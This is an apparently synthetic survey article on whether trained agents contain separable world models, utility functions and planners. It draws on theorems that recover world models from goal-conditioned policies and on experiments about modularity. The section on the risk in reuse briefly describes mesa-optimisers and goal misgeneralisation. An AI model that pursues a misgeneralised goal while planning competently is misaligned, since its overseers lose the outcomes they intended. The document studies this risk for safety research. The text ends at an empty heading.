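# World models, utilities and search as reusable modules inside learned agents

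## World models, utilities and search as parts of an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Engineers can build one from separate parts: a world model, which is internal information sufficient to predict an action's results; a utility component, which scores outcomes and so influences which action the agent takes; and a search process, which takes a goal and returns a plan that scores well on it. Most capable systems today are instead neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it performs well, and nobody assigns a function to any of those numbers. Such a network may still end up with separable parts, and it may reuse a part that formed on one task for another. How far either happens is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental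 one. It matters for safety because a network could carry a flawed goal into another task along with a competent planner.

### A program with visible parts

A route planner is a simple example of this division. Its map records junctions, roads and facts about each road, such as length and speed limit. Its cost function turns those facts into one number per road, which may represent travel time, distance or a driver's dislike of tolls. Its search routine looks for the route with the lowest total cost. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method, works outward from the start by repeatedly extending the lowest-cost partial route, and stops when that route ends at the destination.

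Valhalla, an open-source routing engine, keeps the parts separate in its code. Mapzen's *Dynamic Costing via Sif* explains that tiles hold the map data, a component named Thor searches for paths, and another named Sif calculates the costs while the program runs, so a different costing method produces a different kind of route from the same tiles. The search routines are interchangeable too. Valhalla's *route overview* describes several variants of Dijkstra's algorithm, including one for public transport, all of which take their costs from Sif.

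Suppose two roads lead from a town to an airport. The motorway is 60 kilometres long and its traffic moves at 100 kilometres an hour, while the lane is 40 kilometres long and its traffic moves at 50. The motorway takes 36 minutes and the lane takes 48, so a planner that minimises travel time picks the motorway. If the cost function measures distance instead, the planner picks the lane, even with the same map and search algorithm. With the original cost function and a map on which the motorway is closed, it picks the lane because that is the only open route. If the original map and cost function are kept but A\* replaces Dijkstra's algorithm, the search also adds an estimate of the remaining cost to each partial route. Provided the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the route stays the same and only the amount of computation changes.

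These swaps work because the parts interact through a narrow interface, but that interface also limits them. A cost function can use only what the map records. For example, a cost function for lorries needs bridge heights, so it can't work with a map that omits them.

### The factored agent

The same division, written for an agent that is unsure what its actions will do, gives a short formula. In state s, the agent takes the action a for which this sum is largest:

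Σ P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′), summing over every possible next state s′

Here s is the present state of the world, a is an action open to the agent, and s′ is a state that might follow. The world model gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′. U(s′) is the utility of s′, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of the states that might follow, each weighted by its probability. Search finds the action with the highest expected utility.

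If the motorway jams one day in ten, and the drive then takes 120 minutes, its expected time is 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 120 = 44.4 minutes, still better than the lane's 48. If P changes so that jams come one day in five, the motorway's expected time rises to 52.8 minutes and the lane becomes the better choice. The choice can also change if P stays as it was and U changes. A traveller whose flight closes in an hour might score arriving in time as 1 and arriving late as 0, which makes the motorway worth 0.9 and the lane 1.

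For longer journeys, *a* stands for a whole plan. Three choices at each of twenty junctions make about 3.5 billion plans, so a search process can rarely try them all. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, calls it a misconception that search means enumerating actions and evaluating each. He requires a search process to accept a goal from a fairly broad range and return a plan that does well on it. A search process is retargetable if it will pursue a different goal when given one, as the route planner does with a new destination.

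*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a research note from a 2024 project, adopts the working hypothesis that agents contain a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. It treats exact maximisation of expected utility as an idealised case, and holds that a much larger class of structures resembles the formula only loosely but still performs well across many environments.

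### A policy with no labelled parts

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and the designer doesn't have to build in any of these parts. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. In a policy trained end to end, one network takes in observations, such as camera images, and produces those probabilities. Training adjusts the whole network at once, and no part of it is labelled as a map or a cost function.

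After each step, the environment gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. Training pushes the policy towards a higher return, the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state. Reward and value can move in opposite directions. For example, a chess player who gives up a queen to force mate loses material but improves the position's value.

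Utility, reward and value are distinct. Reward comes from outside the network, and training does not guarantee that the network will contain a copy of the rule that produced the reward. A value estimate inside the network predicts future reward or success, but it is not necessarily a preference, just as a passenger may correctly expect to be late without wanting to be. The estimate works as a utility component only if it scores the available outcomes and those scores influence which action the agent takes.

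A course at Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, lists a policy, a reward function and a value function as elements of a reinforcement-learning system, with a model of the environment as an optional fourth. Model-based methods use this model to work out the consequences of actions before taking them. Model-free methods adjust the policy or the value function directly from experience. These labels describe what engineers build in, but a model-free agent may still learn a model during training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites mounting evidence that model-free agents learn implicit world models.

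Researchers use probes and ablation to look inside a network. Weights are the numbers set during training, which then stay the same for every input; activations are the numbers the network computes from one particular input. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the position of a wall, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeat a comparison by Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson: an image of a car's speedometer reveals the speed but very little about what moves the car. Researchers address this gap with ablation, in which they remove or zero part of the network and see how its behaviour changes. But removing one part at a time can miss a job that either of two parts can do.

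### Three claims that need different evidence

Writing about world models in agents often conflates three claims: that an agent's behaviour implies certain information, that this information is held in a distinct part of the agent, and that the agent reuses that part across tasks. The route planner helps distinguish them. We can treat it as a sealed box that returns the cheapest route from any junction to any other.

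A user who asked the box about every pair of junctions could map every road that some cheapest route uses, so the box must hold that information in some form. *General agents contain world models* similarly proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which its policy encodes. The paper also gives algorithms for extracting the model. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 position that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations of it.

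None of this determines whether the box holds a map and a search routine or a table with one finished route for every pair of junctions. Both would give identical answers, though with 10,000 junctions the table would need about 100 million rows. If a road closes, the map needs only one changed entry, but the table needs a correction in every row whose route used that road. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* raises the same difficulty with a table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table can match any well-performing agent, yet it has no meaningful internal structure. Its length grows exponentially with time, so a limit on the length of the agent's description would rule it out.

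Wentworth gives no weight to proofs of behavioural equivalence. He counts a search process as part of a system only if it is mostly isolated, taking in a goal, putting out a plan and exchanging no other informative signal with the rest of the system. He expects something similar of the world model but leaves open what queries the search process should be able to make of it. The same caution applies to utilities, because describing how an agent acts is different from assuming, as *agents over cartesian world models* explicitly does, that the agent maximises an explicit utility function.

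Even a fairly short program, not just a giant table, can lack the division between modelling and planning. Alex Flint sketches one in a comment on Wentworth's post. The program starts with some plan and repeatedly improves it. At each step it draws several candidate world models, scores each on the objective that a modeller would use, and nudges the plan in the direction that does better under each model, giving more weight to models with better scores. In the limit the plan should match that of an agent that first settled its beliefs and then planned, but the computer's memory never holds a world model representing those beliefs overall. Flint concedes that the combined version will generally need more computation, and says he would be very interested in a proof that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning apart. His construction is an outline that relies on convergence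 results for gradient descent, but it is still a good reason not to infer that an agent has a separate planner just because it plans well.

An agent can have separate parts without reusing them across tasks. A planner for both cars and bicycles might contain one map with two cost functions, or two complete planners, each divided into its own map and cost function. A wrong street length would affect both car and bicycle routes only if the map is shared. This suggests that we can test a network for reuse by changing a part and checking whether behaviour shifts on several tasks at once. Reuse also doesn't require separate parts, since engineers who continue training a network on a new task start with everything in it, however intermixed.

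### What counts as a module

A module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and that someone could remove, change or reuse with little effect on the network's other jobs. Researchers measure modularity in several ways, and a network can score high on one measure and very low on another.

A network is structurally modular if it contains groups of units with denser connections within the group than to the rest of the network. The usual score, Q, compares this clustering with that of a randomly connected graph. A network is functionally modular if removing or changing one part affects one job and spares the others. Béna and Goodman tested whether structural modularity leads to functional modularity in small networks, each with two modules of 25 neurons. Each module saw its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to recognise one of the two digits, and which one depended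 on whether they were both odd or both even, so in principle the modules needed to exchange only about one bit. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. In this design Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), which cannot exceed 0.5 and passes 0.4 once fewer than about one in nine of those connections remain. Even with Q above 0.4, the modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. These are toy networks on a toy task, but one such case is enough to show that knowing how a network is wired is not sufficient to tell which part does which job.

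Informational modularity concerns what an agent's memory keeps. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers an agent whose tasks fall into blocks, such as questions about traffic and questions about fuel. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets on some traffic question, an agent with a low enough average error cannot often store them as the same memory state. The same holds within every block, though the guarantee is weaker for blocks that come up rarely. The agent's memory therefore keeps the distinctions that each block requires, but it may keep them all in the same neurons, with no separate part for each block that could be removed.

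The term "functional modularity" has no settled meaning. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) divides the field into structural approaches, which look at weights, and functional approaches, which look at activations or the information they represent. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates "functional modularity" from correlations between neurons' activities. Neurons that are active together may or may not pass the removal test, so the term means little unless the reader knows how the modularity was measured.

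Philosophers of mind often use "module" in a more demanding sense. Jerry Fodor's 1983 book lists nine marks of a mental module, among them speed, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these marks "to some interesting extent", and he considered one of them, informational encapsulation, more or less essential. An encapsulated system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere, which is why two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor denied that the systems behind practical reasoning are modular. Later writers who extend modularity to planning and decision-making, such as Peter Carruthers, use a looser definition. A separable planner in a neural network also needs a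 looser definition to count as a module, because a search process that consults a world model stored elsewhere is not encapsulated, even though an engineer might be able to replace it without changing the rest of the network.

### The risk in reuse

Separable parts would make an agent easier to inspect and repair, but they also make it possible for the agent to fail by using a component shaped by one task on another, where nobody has checked it. For example, a lorry driver might use a route planner whose cost function was written for cars. Even with an accurate map and an exact search, the planner could choose a route under a bridge that is too low for the lorry. Years of use by car drivers would not have revealed the fault, because bridge heights made no difference to them. Such a fault is harder to foresee in a trained network, because nobody wrote the cost function and nobody may know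 whether there is one. Training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. If that objective agreed with the intended one in training but diverges from it in a new setting, the agent will plan as well as before but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

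## What good performance forces an agent to represent

Good behaviour can show what an agent must know, but not that it has a separate planner or cost function. A selection theorem states what internal structure an agent must have, or tends to have, if some process selected it for performance. The most precise selection theorems so far concern world models. They prove that certain information exists somewhere in the agent, but do not establish whether it is stored in a distinct part.

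Their best-known precursor is the Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* explains why the proof supports much less than the title. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must take one definite action in each state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But a mapping that gives the same action in every state also qualifies. If a house is so cold that constant heating is best, a thermostat stuck at "on" counts as a model of the house, even though it can't be used to predict anything.

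Representation theorems in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. But a theorist can fit such beliefs even to a policy that picks actions at random, so the fit doesn't show whether the agent has learned how its environment works.

### Questioning a policy with either-or goals

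Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind closed this gap in 2025 with a theorem that assumes the agent succeeds in a real environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent fully observes the current one. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions, and it always has at least two actions to choose from.

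The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals, to be completed in a fixed order, has depth n. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. The agent has regret of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For a goal that the best policy reaches 80% of the time, a regret of 0.1 allows a success rate as low as 72%. This definition concerns only the agent's performance and makes no assumption about its architecture or training.

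The proof works by questioning the policy. Suppose we want to find out how often a motorway jams when a driver joins it at a certain junction. We give the agent a goal with two branches:

- turn left now, then join the motorway at that junction ten times and meet a jam at most k times; or
- turn right now, then join it ten times and meet a jam more than k times.

The first turn only commits the agent to a branch. Nothing it does afterwards changes the odds of a jam, so it does best to choose the branch whose outcome is more likely. When k is small, that usually means turning right. As we raise k one step at a time, an optimal agent switches to the left when k reaches the median number of jams in ten attempts. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two jams is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The agent therefore switches at k = 3, and we estimate the probability as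 three in ten.

An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With a regret of 0.5, it may choose any branch at least half as likely as the other, so in this example it could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, giving an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function, which is a world model. We need only the agent's first action each time, not its weights or activations.

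### How accurate the recovered model is

Write P for the true probability of a transition and P̂ for the estimate. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt takes two subgoals, one for reaching the junction and joining the motorway and one for the result. The opening turn adds one more, so a goal of depth 51 contains 25 attempts and a goal of depth 501 contains 250. For P = 0.5 and a regret of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at depth 51 and √(0.5/450), or about 0.033, at depth 501. An agent that meets the standard at depth 501 must hold enough information to place P between roughly 0.47 and 0.53.

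Long goals can make up for poor performance. A regret of 0.9 allows an agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error bound at depth 501 is 0.1. For any regret below 1, we can make the error as small as we like by requiring the agent to meet that regret on long enough goals.

The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01 and the regret is 0.1, the bound at depth 501 is about 0.0066, two-thirds of the probability itself. At depth 51 it is about 0.021, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited horizons or some regret need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions. An extracted model would therefore be least reliable for checking whether an agent's plans risk rare accidents.

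They also tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, but a simplified version of the algorithm still worked well on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error fell from 0.066 at goal depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 300. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because deeper goals can't reveal what the agent never learned. The agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the algorithm had no access to, so the experiment shows that the extraction works but doesn't test whether an agent without a built-in model forms one.

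Scale is another obstacle. Even this toy environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs several questions. A world described by 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. Richens and colleagues call for more scalable algorithms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The paper describes its result as showing that there is no model-free path to general agents. This doesn't rule out model-free training, which may well produce a general agent, but the agent's policy will encode a model even if no one intended it to. The paper also states that the theorem proves the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would apply even to a giant lookup table, which does no planning.

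The theorem also doesn't require the whole model to be present at any one moment. The questioner assembles it from the agent's answers for many goals, and for each goal the network only has to compute which branch is more likely. The necessary information could be spread across the weights, with a different part affecting the activations each time. To show that an agent consults a model, researchers have to look inside the network, as they did when they found a transition model in an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

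The result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A one-step goal specifies a set of acceptable next states, and the best action is the one most likely to lead to a state in that set. The agent needs to know only which action that is, and this does not determine the probabilities. A driver trying to reach the airport on time would choose the motorway over the lane whether the routes' chances of getting there on time were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

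The formal proof uses the extreme case of an environment where every action in a given state has the same effect. All actions then tie whatever the transition probabilities are, so any list of best actions for one-step goals is optimal. The list is therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any particular transition, and no procedure could use it to narrow that range. Longer goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare different numbers of occurrences of the same event. Even when all actions have identical effects, the probability of a jam determines whether "at most three jams in ten" or "more than three jams in ten" is likelier.

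### Randomised agents and hidden states

The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a fully visible environment, and many trained agents have neither. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A randomising policy may choose the better branch only some of the time, so the questioner looks for the point where it starts to choose the left turn more often than the right. This works only if the regret is below 0.5, because at 0.5 an agent could toss a fair coin on every question and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, a regret of 0.1 and a depth of 501, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.046, compared with 0.033 in the deterministic case.

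Cifuentes also found that a much smaller set of goals is enough when the policy is deterministic. These goals compare one unbroken run with another, such as two jams in a row against five clear journeys in a row, instead of counting jams in ten attempts. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

The result for hidden states uses goals that refer to the true states of the world, which the agent cannot see, so an agent might reach a goal without knowing it. If every state looks the same, the agent can do no better on these goals after its first action than move at random. Its skill lies entirely in using that first action to pick the more likely branch, which still requires knowledge of the hidden probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be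 optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary agents in partly visible environments, since people usually train and judge those agents on outcomes that someone can observe and with some preference for speed.

### Prediction as betting

Nayebi addresses the same two problems differently and requires less competence of the agent. *General agents contain world models* bounds the agent's regret on its worst goal, whereas Nayebi bounds only its average regret over a set of goals, so an agent can meet the bound while doing badly on a few of them.

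The method turns every prediction into a bet. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that might follow, such as "join the motorway" and "arrive within 40 minutes". The agent bets for or against the event, the actions go ahead, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. Let p be the probability of the event given the history so far, and let m be the margin, the distance between p and one-half. If the agent places the wrong bet with probability w, its regret is

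δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For p = 0.75, the margin is 0.25. Always betting on the event succeeds 75% of the time, and always betting against it succeeds 25% of the time. The difference is 0.5 out of a possible 0.75, so the multiplier is two-thirds, and a regret of 0.01 allows the wrong bet at most 1.5% of the time. For p = 0.5, the multiplier is zero, and the agent can bet either way. Nayebi writes c(γ) for the multiplier at margin γ, so c(0.25) = 2/3. Bets with larger margins have multipliers at least this large.

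Applying this to the either-or goals in a fully visible environment gives another bound on the error of the recovered transition model. For any chosen margin γ, the average error is at most t/√n + δ/c(γ), plus a small term of order 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts, δ is the average regret, and t depends only on γ. The first term shrinks as the goals get longer, but the second does not. Under this weaker standard of competence, an agent with low average regret can be badly wrong about a small share of transitions, however long the goals are.

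When the agent sees only part of the state, simple bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below 0.5. An agent that bets on every event with a probability above 0.5 behaves the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that the probabilities generally can't be recovered even from perfect betting, and then replaces the option of betting against the event with a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a 70% ticket but not to an 80% ticket, its estimate lies between the two. With K evenly spaced tickets and average regret δ, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten tickets and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

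Even a perfect transition model omits some causal knowledge. Nayebi compares two worlds, each with a button and a hidden coin. In the first, the coin alone determines whether a light comes on. In the second, pressing the button reverses the coin's effect. The light comes on half the time in both worlds, whether or not the agent presses the button, so their transition probabilities are identical. But if the light came on when the agent had not pressed the button, it would still have come on with a press in the first world but not in the second. Success on the tests therefore forces an agent to know what its actions tend to cause, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion had it acted differently.

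### What an agent's memory must keep

Nayebi's theorem about memory applies to pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose a driver reaches the same junction on two mornings, and it looks the same both times. On the first morning the radio had reported clear roads, and the chance of arriving within 40 minutes is 75%. On the second it had reported a crash, and the chance is 25%.

If the driver's memory stores both histories as the same state, the driver bets on arriving in time with the same probability q on both mornings. The bet is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first morning and q on the second, which averages to one-half whatever q is. Regret is at least c(γ) times the probability of a wrong bet, so the average regret on this pair is at least c(γ)/2, or one-third when γ = 0.25. The driver can avoid this loss only by remembering the radio report.

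Now draw many pairs of histories and many tests at random. Let A be the aliased share: the proportion of draws in which the memory merges the two histories although the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. These draws alone contribute at least A × c(γ)/2 to the average regret. Rearranging gives

A ≤ 2 × regret / c(γ)

The theorem improves on the Good Regulator argument because it requires tests in which the right bet depends on the history. A constant policy, such as the stuck thermostat, cannot do well on these tests.

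Suppose next that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as traffic and fuel, and that block i makes up a fraction pᵢ of all tests. The overall regret is the average of the regrets in the blocks, weighted by these fractions. No block can have negative regret, so the regret within block i is at most the overall regret divided by pᵢ. Putting this into the previous inequality gives Nayebi's Corollary 3:

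Aᵢ ≤ 2 × regret / (pᵢ × c(γ))

With γ = 0.25 and an overall regret of 0.01, the aliased share is at most 0.02 / (0.2 × 2/3), or 15%, for a block that makes up a fifth of the tests. For a block that makes up only 2% of the tests, the formula gives 150%, which is no constraint because a share can't exceed 100%. The agent could forget everything relevant to that block and still have an overall regret of 0.01. To guarantee a share of at most 15% there too, the overall regret would have to fall to 0.001.

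This is the informational modularity introduced earlier, and it doesn't require separate parts. Suppose two agents must each remember whether the road is jammed and whether the tank is full. Let x be +1 for a clear road and −1 for a jam, and let y be +1 for a full tank and −1 for an empty one. The first agent stores x in one neuron and y in another, while the second stores x + y in one neuron and x − y in another. The four possible situations produce four different patterns in both memories, so neither memory merges histories that differ in x or y. With suitable readouts, both agents can have zero regret on traffic and on fuel, and both satisfy the corollary.

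Ablation affects the two memories differently. Removing the first neuron from the tidy memory destroys the traffic information and leaves the fuel information intact. Removing the first neuron from the mixed memory leaves only x − y. If x and y have opposite signs, this difference still identifies both. If they have the same sign, the difference is zero, and the agent can no longer tell a clear road and a full tank from a jam and an empty tank. Both jobs suffer equally, so the mixed memory has no functional modules.

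Another of Nayebi's corollaries shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same sufficiently rich tests and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match up to an invertible recoding. The tidy and mixed memories are recodings of each other, because x and y can be calculated from x + y and x − y, and vice versa. The theorems therefore don't determine which one training produces. That depends on other factors, such as a penalty on connections.

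Nayebi also mentions two other 2026 extensions, one by Khetarpal and colleagues and one by Harwood and colleagues, and groups both with work on recovering explicit models in fully observed settings.

### When a network counts as having a world model

In these theorems, a world model is an approximation of the transition function, but other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators. It notes that, on the broadest reading, any action policy implicitly contains a model of the world.

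Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg proposed stricter criteria in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They focus on whether a network represents the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A simple probe, typically linear, must be able to read that state from the activations, and the network must use this representation to compute its output. The representation must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If a linear probe could read the board directly from the input, for example, finding it in the activations would show nothing about what the network had learned.

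Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet their criteria without having the information to predict what follows from an action. The theorems do cover the effects of actions, but they cannot show that the agent uses what it knows. Researchers usually test for use by altering the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes as it would if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular. They argue that an agent that adapts correctly to such changes must already have a causal model, so a test that requires this adaptation assumes part of what it is meant to establish. The objection is strongest when researchers use the test to define a world model. As an experiment, the test still separates information that affects behaviour from information that is readable but doesn't affect it.

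### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

Several experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a start and a destination, the models almost always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually read the current junction from their activations, so by those measures they had learned the map.

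Vafa and colleagues then used two tests of coherence. They checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same junction, given the same destination, and different continuations after routes to different junctions. Models trained on efficient routes did poorly on both tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the turns that a model produced, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they forced detours by replacing about 1% of a model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Models trained on random walks through the city handled detours far better.

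A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and other colleagues, examined what a model carries over to a related task. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new ones very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. They found a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's law, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems. In the board game Othello, their models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves.

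These results are consistent with the theorems, because the networks did not meet the standard of competence that the theorems assume. In a street grid a given turn always leads to the same place, so every P is either 0 or 1 and the error bound of *General agents contain world models* is zero. One could therefore recover every street correctly from any agent with regret below 1 on all the either-or goals. If the correct map cannot be recovered from a policy, that policy must fail completely on at least one of those goals. The taxi models had never trained on such goals. They had learned to continue efficient journeys, which rarely pass through the places where a driver ends up after a forced detour. Random walks visit more of those places, which may explain why they produced more robust models.

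Nayebi's weaker standard leaves more room for incoherence. If forced detours make up 1% of the tests, an agent can fail all of them and still have an average regret of 0.01. The memory theorem penalises an agent only for merging histories that need different bets, not for storing one junction in a hundred ways, one for each route that leads there. Such an agent could predict well on familiar journeys, but a correction learned on one route might not carry over to the others.

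A network can also hold the information a new task needs in a form that further training does not readily use, as in the orbit experiment. The positions of the planets over time largely determine the forces on them, so a network that predicts the positions accurately has much of what it needs to calculate the forces. But the network had not learned to treat force as following the same law in every solar system. The theorems imply that a capable agent must know a certain amount about its environment, but they do not guarantee that it will reuse any of that knowledge.

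## What makes training separate components or mix them

The driver's memory can use one neuron for the road and another for the fuel tank, or it can use two neurons that store their sum and difference. Both versions support equally good bets, so training that rewards only performance doesn't favour either. The main candidates for what makes training separate the parts are changing goals, a penalty on connections, and architectures that restrict how parts interact. Efficiency often favours mixing, because an agent that mixes its goal with its knowledge of the world can act well with less computation.

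### Goals that change one piece at a time

Much of the evidence comes from simulated evolution. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of circuits or networks on a task, copies the better ones with small random mutations, and repeats this for many generations. When the task stays fixed, the evolved networks usually don't separate into modules. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that they could evolve modules by regularly switching between "modularly varying goals", which are goals that share subproblems.

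Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits in one experiment. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, a post by Wentworth, circuits selected for a single function were highly non-modular, whereas changing the function every 20 generations produced modular ones. In the other experiment, they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each half of the retina could contain an object, meaning one of a set of target patterns. The networks were tangled when the goal was always to report whether both halves contained an object. Alternating this goal with reporting whether either half contained one produced networks with a module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers.

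If each module outputs 1 when its half contains an object and 0 when it doesn't, a final unit can add the outputs and compare the total with a threshold. The threshold is 2 for the "both" question and 1 for the "either" question, so switching goals requires changing only one number. In a tangled network, the same weights help recognise the objects and combine the answers, so a mutation that corrects the combination will probably damage the recognition. After each switch, the networks that recover in the fewest mutations leave the most copies.

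*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows mathematically how such goals produce modules and why evolution can be much faster under them than under a constant goal. An example with two weights shows how variety can single out a separated solution. An agent has to report the state of the road, x, and computes a·x + b·y, where y is the state of the fuel tank and both states are +1 or −1. If x and y are always equal during one period of training, any weights with a + b = 1 give the right answer, including the mixed pair a = b = 0.5. If x and y are always opposite in the next period, the weights must satisfy a − b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 work in both periods, and those weights ignore the fuel tank. A single training set with both kinds of case would pick out the same weights, so the alternation isn't essential.

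### Attempts to reproduce the effect

McDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, introduces a project on the causes of modularity that began that year at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with Wentworth as mentor. The team tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's (2005) retina result and mostly failed. Its networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, across all the mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes it tried. The team used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for choosing which networks to copy and did not attempt the logic circuits, but it argued that an effect as general as their paper suggests should survive small changes in method.

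The team's tentative explanation was that repeatedly switching between the same two goals selects for networks tuned to that switch. Some tangled network may need even fewer changes than a modular one to get from "both" to "either", and selection would then favor it. If so, training should draw from a large set of goals with the same subproblems and never repeat one, so that no network can adapt to a particular switch. The team also had not ruled out that its algorithm couldn't find modular solutions at all.

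A reader of the project's posts ran a small test of varying goals with a modern network that saw two handwritten digits side by side. In some runs, the network always learned to predict their sum, x + y. In others, it learned to predict ax + by, with a and b varying during training until both were fixed at 1 for the last 10 of 100 passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. If separate parts handled the two digits, many activations should stay the same. Over roughly four runs of each kind, the average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, about a fifth less. Some runs with varying goals failed to learn anything, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure. The result suggests that varying goals had a modest effect, but doesn't show that the part for one digit could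 be removed while the part for the other kept working.

Simulations of gene networks also give mixed results. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes networks whose target pattern of activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes took part in the changing contest. In an earlier model by Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner, modularity increased when each network had to be able to produce two partly overlapping patterns. The models differ in several other ways, so alternating targets may not explain the different results. But the difference between alternating and simultaneous targets could matter for trained agents. An agent that takes its goal as an input must serve every goal with the same weights, which is closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's condition.

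It is also unclear which changes of goal count as modular. The Camp team proposed that a change is modular if two networks exist, one good at each goal, that differ only within a single submodule. A commenter pointed out that large networks often need only about a tenth of their parameters. Changing only that tenth could then turn a network for any goal into a network for any other, so every change would count as modular. Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the team, accepted the objection. Without a better definition, the theory can't predict which sets of goals will produce modules.

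### A cost on connections

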